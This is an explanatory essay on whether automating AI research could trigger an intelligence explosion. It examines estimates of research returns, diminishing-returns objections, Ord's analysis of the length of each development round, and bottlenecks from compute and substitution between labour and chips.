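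Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* applies the same idea to human history. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm. On average, a doubling of the population more than doubled output, so more people could survive and the next doubling came sooner. This shows that such feedback can speed up growth for a long time, although it took many centuries.

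For AI, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The table gives Epoch's central estimates. The last column converts them to the growth exponent on the generous assumption that λ = 1.

| Field | Research return (λ/β) | Growth exponent r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
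| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The estimate for image recognition covers 2012 to 2022, when efficiency doubled about every nine months. Its 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate allows for gains that slow down over time. For language models, which matter more here, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch that put the research return as high or higher. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone, with hardware held constant, was "at least decently likely".

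Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed this up with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They chose a range for each uncertain quantity, using evidence where they had it and their own judgement elsewhere, and ran a simulation many times with values from those ranges. For the research return, they used 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, and they let it fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software progress would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, and the range for the research return includes both values that make progress slow down quickly and values that make it accelerate sharply.

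The main weakness of such estimates is the measure of research input. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree so much because the existing work rests on flawed data and models. Counting researchers, for example, leaves out the computing power they use for experiments. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles. Based on headcount, the research return seems to be about 1.6. But if computing power for experiments grew faster than the staff, so that total research input also tripled, the return is only 1. Only the higher estimate, which leaves out computing power, implies that progress will accelerate.

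### The dispute over diminishing returns

Many critics of the intelligence explosion doubt that self-improvement could overcome diminishing returns. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued this in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using computer chess as his example. Chess players' strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent. From the 1980s on, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line.

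Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, with the rate of improvement depending on the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow like T × log(T), where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. In the growth equation, r would keep falling toward zero, reaching about 0.14 by the time intelligence had risen a thousandfold. Felten thought such diminishing returns were plausible for machine design, though not certain, and used them to challenge Good's use of "unquestionably".

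In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten told a commenter that people could now make practically unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess machines, but that doing so would change human life very little. Other readers objected to the choice of scale, and CITP records that some thought a linear rise in Elo should count as an exponential rise in quality. They have a point. Every 400-point gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in those odds.

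Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by measuring a capability gain through its effect on research. They count a gain as one doubling if it raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies of the old model would. Elo ratings can't be converted into this unit, because a stronger chess program isn't better at writing chess programs. But Epoch's figure for chess, which uses efficiency instead of Elo, is also below 1, so Felten may well be right about chess. The figures for the other fields in the table are above 1, and it is unclear which of those fields AI research most resembles.

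The philosopher David Thorstad raises broader objections. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* begins with the argument that a claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than any human within months or years needs extraordinary evidence. Thorstad also argues that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more effort. The examples include Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistor density on computer chips. Another *Summary* mentions drug and agricultural research, where spending has brought rapidly diminishing returns.

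Moore's law does show ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up its pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period. The research return was therefore around 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if difficulty grows faster than the research workforce, and Thorstad's examples don't establish that for AI.

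Yudkowsky gave the other side's most detailed argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the history of science is little evidence about researchers whose brains improve, because scientists' numbers and tools grew while their brains stayed the same. He looked to human evolution instead. Natural selection produced modern humans from ape-like ancestors within a few million years, and did not seem to need longer and longer for each further gain in intelligence. That suggests the returns to better brain design were not falling steeply over that range.

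This is a reason to doubt that better minds bring the same diminishing returns as larger teams. But evolution is only one case, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger as human societies grew more complex, which would hide diminishing returns. Evolution also worked on brains that had to grow in the womb and survive on a limited food supply, so its rate of progress may not carry over to software. Neither side has measured what happens when AI researchers themselves improve. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out what such a measurement would have to show.

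### The 15 percent threshold

Counting copies of an AI researcher leaves out the quality of each copy, so Cunningham and colleagues put capability into the loop directly. Better algorithms raise capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity. The loop produces self-sustaining acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

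research return × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. They then estimate the terms one at a time:

- **Research return:** about 1. Efficiency was roughly tripling every year, and so were the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments.
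- **Research effort gained from capability:** unknown. Studies of how much AI speeds up work don't report their results in a form that fits.
- **Capability gained from efficiency:** about 6.5. This comes from the relationship between training compute and index scores across models, in which tripling the compute adds about 7 points. It assumes that better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute does.

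Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newest models in the calculation, scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI did not measurably speed up engineers at the start of this period. By the end, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold.

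The 9 percent figure indicates how strong the loop was. An outside improvement worth one point would raise research productivity by 9 percent, which would eventually add about 0.56 of a point. That gain would add another 0.32, and so on, bringing the total to about 2.3 points. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the effect of every outside improvement, but it needs a continuing supply of them to keep producing gains.

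Whether the true figure is above or below the threshold is quite uncertain. The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, because staff estimated it themselves and human labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, even a doubling is only about 4 percent per point.

The threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues took their estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, from a 2024 study. Ho's 2026 estimate is tenfold. If research input still tripled each year, the research return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But research input has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total input also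 grew tenfold a year, the research return would be back at 1.

The average also doesn't show any change within the period. Suppose productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first eight points and 2.7-fold over the last eight. The overall gain would still be fourfold, but productivity would have risen 13 percent per point over the last eight. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and that self-sustaining acceleration remains possible in the near future.

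Their paper also estimates the unknown term another way, which makes the threshold look harder to reach. A 2023 comparison of training and running costs implies that one point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI. At 30 percent per point, reaching the threshold would require spending about half of the budget on running AI. At 15 percent, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. No public data show this share, and the 2023 comparison may be a poor guide to current agents.

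All these calculations hold chips and data constant. But more capable models also bring in revenue, which pays for more of both. This creates additional, slower feedback loops that could push progress past the threshold even if research alone could not.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the same threshold with an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In the same way, improvements multiply if each one leads to more than one further improvement of equal size. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is

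χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder further progress becomes. If all of the benefit survives and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, as in the earlier derivation, the number is λ/β.

Suppose a one-point gain could raise research productivity by 12 percent, but half the benefit is lost because people can't review the AI's work quickly enough. If the same gain makes further progress 8 percent harder, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 12/8 = 0.75, and the effects of each improvement die out. If better reviewing lets 80 percent of the benefit through, the number rises to 1.2. A company could cross the threshold of 1 by reorganising its work, without a more capable model.

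You can't tell from fast progress which side of the threshold a company is on. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips, money or staff speed up progress but leave the reproduction number unchanged, because they also use up the good ideas faster. A company with a number of 0.7 can progress quickly while another at 1.1 progresses slowly and pulls ahead only later. The length of each round also limits how fast improvements can multiply. The slope of a benchmark chart is therefore weak evidence about whether acceleration is self-sustaining.

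The threshold can also apply to an industry instead of a single company. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 further improvements at the same company and 0.3 at the other, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company would sustain acceleration alone, but progress across the two would accelerate because each improvement leads to 1.1 others in total. Measurements inside one company would miss the improvements it leads to at the other.

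### Narrow and broad capabilities

Chalmers's point that a loop may amplify one ability and leave others behind is part of Cunningham and colleagues' model. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so efficiency and narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad capabilities improve no faster than before.

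Acceleration could be narrow if AI became superhuman at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster, while progress elsewhere depended on data that is slow to collect. For example, a system might cut the cost of training tenfold without learning much more about managing a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Its effects could still be large, because it would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check.

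Felten's comparison with Moore's law supports the same conclusion. By Felten's count, computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades. People used some of that power to find drugs and evaluate treatments, but health improved only gradually.

But the separation may not last. A narrow system searching for higher benchmark scores could discover, for instance, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help with the hospital.

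### Why a value measured today may not last

Jones's equation treats λ and β as constants, but they might change, for example because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model has two stages that each require 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold reduction in that stage, to 5 units, lowers the total from 100 to 55. Eliminating the stage entirely lowers the total to 50, so progress on that stage alone can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other stage.

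Some improvements also have little room left. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. Burtsev models this more generally by making progress harder as a research approach nears its limits. For example, if the starting point is 0 and the limit is 1, difficulty could rise at a rate of 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway point and 10 at 0.8. With feedback of constant strength 5, the reproduction number at those points would be 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5. It would reach the threshold of 1 at position 0.6, ending the explosion with 40 percent of the distance left. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further out and start another explosion.

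The numbers could also rise as AI takes over more research tasks. While AI does only a small part of research, improving it adds little to total research effort. Once it does more, the same gain in capability adds more effort, so a value measured during partial automation may be too low for later stages. Estimates based on data from human researchers may also be wrong for AI, because λ could differ. Thousands of copies of one model might waste more effort than a diverse human team by all trying the same idea, or they might waste less by sharing results instantly.

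Policy could change the exponent too. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might restrain AI research when progress seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with COVID-19 restrictions. That could keep r close to 1 for some time, even though an exponent of exactly 1 would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence.

Finally, all the historical estimates come from a time when training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and about 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new methods may therefore help only with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency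 from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing. If real progress is anything like this, estimates of r from the past decade are too high for a world in which only software improves. But researchers may have found methods that suit growing compute because that is what they had. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount. Nobody has yet measured how many such methods exist.

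## Timing each round of improvement

With a growth exponent of 1.2, the growth equation took efficiency to infinity in about 46 months. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every small gain immediately speeds up the next one. Real improvement comes in rounds, because a company has to finish building a system before that system can help with its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord works out how these rounds change the result. He calls the length of a round the generation time, the biological term for the time between parents and their children.

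Ord compares recursive self-improvement to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time it takes to travel back to the microphone. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI development can last months.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows by its own square each month. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one month. If the gain arrives only at the end of each month, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but every value is finite. Larger gains wouldn't change this, because only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

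### The two conditions for reaching infinity

Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The round times add up to a finite number: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
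- The gains add up to infinity: ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that total. If the round times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

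Rounds can shrink toward zero and still fail the Zeno condition, which requires their total length to be finite. If the rounds last 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the third and fourth together last more than half a month, as do the next four combined and the next eight combined, so the total grows past any limit. Rounds of 1 month, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink fast enough to meet the condition, and add up to about 1.64 months.

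Enormous gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly, and very short rounds can't make up for gains that run out. Ord shows how sharp the division is with a pair of examples, here in months with capability starting at 1:

- Round n lasts 1/n months, and each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. After four rounds, or just over two months, capability is a number with 620 digits. It never reaches infinity.
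- Round n lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. After 50 months, capability has risen by about 69. It reaches infinity in month 101.

Of these two processes, the one without a singularity would be far more dramatic to live through. The presence of a singularity is therefore a poor test of whether an intelligence explosion would matter, and Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. His theorem shows that a claim of growth to infinity is mainly a claim about how short the rounds of improvement can get.

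### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an explosion that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. The first doubling takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

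and computing speed would be infinite at the end of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speeds don't even need to double. If the computers of round n are n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

Solomonoff's arithmetic is correct, but the 11th doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the 20th about two minutes. Each doubling would require designing, manufacturing and installing a faster chip in that time. Faster thinking would shorten the design work but not speed up a factory's chemical processes. The example also leaves out the growing research effort behind Moore's law. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of any round of AI development can get arbitrarily close to zero. This is an engineering judgement, not part of the theorem, but it is hard to dispute for any round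 that includes making or moving physical things.

### Acceleration with a shortest possible round

Suppose rounds last 8, 4, 2 and 1 months and then can't get any shorter, and each round doubles capability. The table compares this with a process whose rounds keep halving in length forever.

| Round | Finishes if halving continues | Finishes if no round is under 1 month | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
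| 1 | Month 8 | Month 8 | 2 |
| 4 | Month 15 | Month 15 | 16 |
| 5 | Month 15.5 | Month 16 | 32 |
| 10 | Month 15.98 | Month 21 | 1,024 |
| 16 | Month 15.9998 | Month 27 | 65,536 |

If rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, capability reaches infinity in month 16. A minimum round length means that capability instead doubles every month from month 15 onwards, or grows about 4,000-fold (2¹²) a year. Because the growth rate then stays constant, capability never reaches infinity.

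Growth can also keep accelerating with rounds of fixed length, provided each round adds a larger percentage than the last. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second, but it is finite at every date. In equations of the type used in the previous section, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord argues that once rounds have a minimum length, acceleration without a singularity becomes the normal case.

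Burtsev reaches a similar limit from the reproduction number, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If it is 1.2 and a round takes half a year, as Burtsev assumes, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.2-fold per round, or 1.44-fold a year. More staff and chips bring growth closer to that limit but can't raise growth above it. Cutting the round to one month would raise the limit to about ninefold a year.

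Charts of AI progress usually give a doubling time, which is easy to confuse with generation time, the length of one round. A round that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as a round that quadruples it in two. Doubling time can also shrink toward zero without any round becoming shorter. In the series that ran from 1 to 3,263,442, the fifth round produces almost 11 doublings, so the doubling time has fallen below three days, although the round still takes a month.

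### How long real rounds take

AI development contains many loops, and their rounds differ enormously in length. These figures are rough.

| What the loop improves | Length of a round |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds for a small edit, hours if each edit needs a proper test |
| Post-training | Probably weeks to months; companies publish no regular figures |
| Pretraining | 3 to 4 months for the largest runs, plus the research before them |
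| Chip design | Often more than a year, including manufacture |
| Chip-making equipment | Up to decades for a new technology |

Ord's examples of how long a round of improvement takes range from seconds, for designing a better scaffold, to decades, for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips. Testing makes scaffold rounds longer. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days, or about two hours each.

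Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) says outsiders estimate that the largest runs take 3 to 4 months. gw also guesses that 5 to 6 months separated the base models behind two OpenAI systems, Spud and Astra 6.2. The gap is longer than the run because other work comes first. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the final run, companies run experiments at several scales, generate training data and train models that they never release.

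These runs have not been getting shorter. Leaked figures reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, for 90 to 100 days, about as long as the estimates for 2026. Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models had lengthened by 20% a year since 2010. Developers have mostly used better chips and algorithms to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, since Epoch AI estimates that those over about nine months make little economic sense, but this limit doesn't show how short runs could be.

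Developers could instead use efficiency gains to shorten training. The central estimate in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving training time. That takes a sixth doubling, used to train an equally capable model with half the computation, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where a single doubling would be enough to double the pace of research, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the fastest intelligence explosions most.

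That estimate assumes that training runs shorten gradually, and that developers can still spread the work efficiently over many chips. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. In one version, the time for capability to reach infinity rose from 5 months to 16, or to 10 with 30-day training. Capability still reaches infinity in these spreadsheets because they update the AI continuously, with no minimum length for a round. The delays are therefore more informative than the endpoint, and they suggest that an explosion lasting under ten months is unlikely unless training becomes much faster first, or large gains come from changes that need no retraining.

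### Why the fastest loops change the least

Scaffold loops are the obvious source of such changes. At two hours per rewrite, a scaffold loop could repeat about 1,500 times during a four-month pretraining run. But the model inside the scaffold stays the same, and a scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model has. If each good rewrite gains half as much as the one before, as in Chalmers's shrinking series, the total gain is limited no matter how many rewrites there are. Such a loop fails the boundlessness condition, and speeding it up only makes it reach its limit sooner.

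A slow loop, such as developing new chip-making equipment, can increase the computing power available for every kind of AI research, but it may take decades. Ord expects quick loops to run out of improvements while the rest of the development process stays unchanged. They can start again when a slower loop produces a new model, so the slower loop limits the overall rate of improvement.

Post-training may be an important exception. It comes after pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company can therefore make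 large gains without repeating pretraining, the slowest part of training. It is less clear whether it can do this repeatedly with the same pretrained model.

### The four phases of an explosion

If rounds shorten up to a point, and each improves capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases:

1. **Human-paced exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady rate.
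2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
3. **Machine-paced exponential.** Rounds are as short as they can be. Growth is steady again, but much faster than before.
4. **Plateau.** Improvements run out and the curve flattens, either at a true ceiling or because the system has become too complex to improve further.

Suppose the process with a one-month minimum stopped when capability reached about a million times its starting level, which is 20 doublings. The shortening rounds would supply four of them, and the machine-paced phase would supply the other 16, from month 15 to month 31. Nearly all of the growth would happen after acceleration had ended, so a company could be making its largest gains while correctly reporting that its progress was no longer accelerating.

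If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, progress in the machine-paced phase would follow a straight line. If improvements ran out while rounds were still getting shorter, that phase might never begin.

### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines. A system that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails once every 10 tasks on average. At 99 percent it fails once every 100, and at 99.9 percent once every 1,000. If reliability then rises to 100 percent, the time between failures becomes infinite, although the success rate has risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

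Ord compares this to a puzzle about black holes. In the original 1916 mathematics, a quantity became infinite at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has a similar weakness. It measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's test, however long they were. The model could still be bad at learning from a few examples or at skills the test leaves out. A later model could also do the same tasks with much less computing power. And perfect reliability wouldn't make the next round of development infinitely short.

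The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, which caused the dispute over chess ratings, matters less here. It can affect whether a curve seems to accelerate, but not whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

### What the analysis leaves open

Ord's theorem gives no figure for the shortest possible round, though growth depends heavily on it. If each round doubles capability, a three-month minimum allows 16-fold growth a year, and a two-week minimum allows more than 60 million-fold. The gain per round is just as uncertain. Real loops also overlap, because researchers keep improving software while a model trains, but Ord's equations describe a single series of rounds. Overlap lets a company produce more improvements at once, but an improvement that depends on a finished model still has to wait for it.

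Past data can't show whether a process is heading for a singularity, because both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens in the infinitely many rounds still to come. For example, the two processes in the earlier table are identical for 15 months. Ord argues that a rising growth rate is still some evidence of an explosion, but that we should combine it with evidence about how much shorter rounds could get.

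Recent figures from OpenAI show why rounds are hard to time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports a measure of how well its pretrained models predict unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in earlier years. Either shorter rounds or larger gains per round could produce such a change. gw proposes a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. A backlog like that would speed up progress only until it ran out.

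Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. A series of these reports would show whether rounds were getting shorter, which a capability chart can't show. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still considers one credible.

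## Finding the input that holds progress back

Shorter rounds and more AI researchers speed up progress only if the other inputs to research keep pace. Research also needs chips for experiments, data, human judgement where AI judgement is poor, and a way to check results. A company that multiplies its research labour by a thousand and leaves everything else the same will usually speed up progress by far less than a thousandfold.

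### The part that keeps its old speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. During the other 10, the team waits for a training run or a manager's decision. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over 10 days. In general, when a fraction f of the work keeps its old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast,

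overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a fraction f of a project's time goes to work that can't be sped up, and the rest of the work becomes s times faster. With f = 0.1, the whole project becomes 5.3 times faster for s = 10 and 9.9 times faster for s = 1,000, and the speed-up can never exceed 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Running several projects at once helps if the 10 days are only waiting, because researchers can work on one project while another trains, but not if those days use up something scarce, such as one person's time. The last few percent of the work also matter a great deal, because speeding up 99 percent of it instead of 90 raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Outsiders therefore learn little about how fast a company could go from its claim to have automated "most" of its research.

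### A formula for labour and chips

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow part. In practice, researchers can often make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe such trade-offs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

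If the weights are equal and K stays at 1, the effect of raising L from 1 to 1,000 depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, the exponents are all −1, so F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. The table gives the gain in research effort for other cases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
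| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a limit. The rows differ little at ten times the labour but greatly at a thousand times, so experience with modest increases is a poor guide to large ones.

Substitution also changes the growth exponent. Whitfill and Wu worked out what happens when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the earlier example, λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and r = 1.2. If σ is above 1, r eventually settles at 1.2. At σ = 1 with equal weights, labour counts for half as much, and r drops to 0.9. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and r falls to 0.6. In this example, the loop therefore accelerates in the long run if σ is above 1 and slows down otherwise.

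Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a similar correction to their own estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. At σ = 1, correcting for this cuts the research return to a third of its value and puts all their central estimates below the threshold of 1.

### Two answers from the same four companies

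Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of σ are based on how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose to use. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. This should have led companies to buy far more compute per employee if they can easily replace labour with it, but should hardly have changed the ratio if they need the two in fixed proportions.

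Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when K was raw computing power, which means that researchers and computing power substitute easily for each other. They then redefined K as the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

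The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose computing power becomes 100 times cheaper while the largest training run uses 1,000 times as much of it. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute then costs ten times as much as before. A company that moves its budget towards compute could be replacing people with cheaper compute, or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

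Neither estimate is solid, partly because both rest on 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, even though the calculation is supposed to show how companies adjust that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 percent of research compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The raw-compute result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices.

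### How far past progress depended on growing compute

Large experiments matter most if the best methods work only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. When they included other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total was still under 100-fold.

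Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, rising in the experiments from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers raised the performance target. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

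Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure relies on a trend continuing across several orders of magnitude. But if they are right, a company whose computing power stopped growing would miss the gains that appear only at larger scale, and it might also overlook its best ideas, because they would look ordinary in small tests.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve the research return, for instance from 1.5 to 0.75, and could "very plausibly" prevent acceleration. The size of the slowdown is a guess, but it shows that even a small dependence on compute could be enough to prevent acceleration.

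### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out several ways around a shortage of chips.

Research depends on how many experiments can be run, not just on the number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to the formula then double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ.

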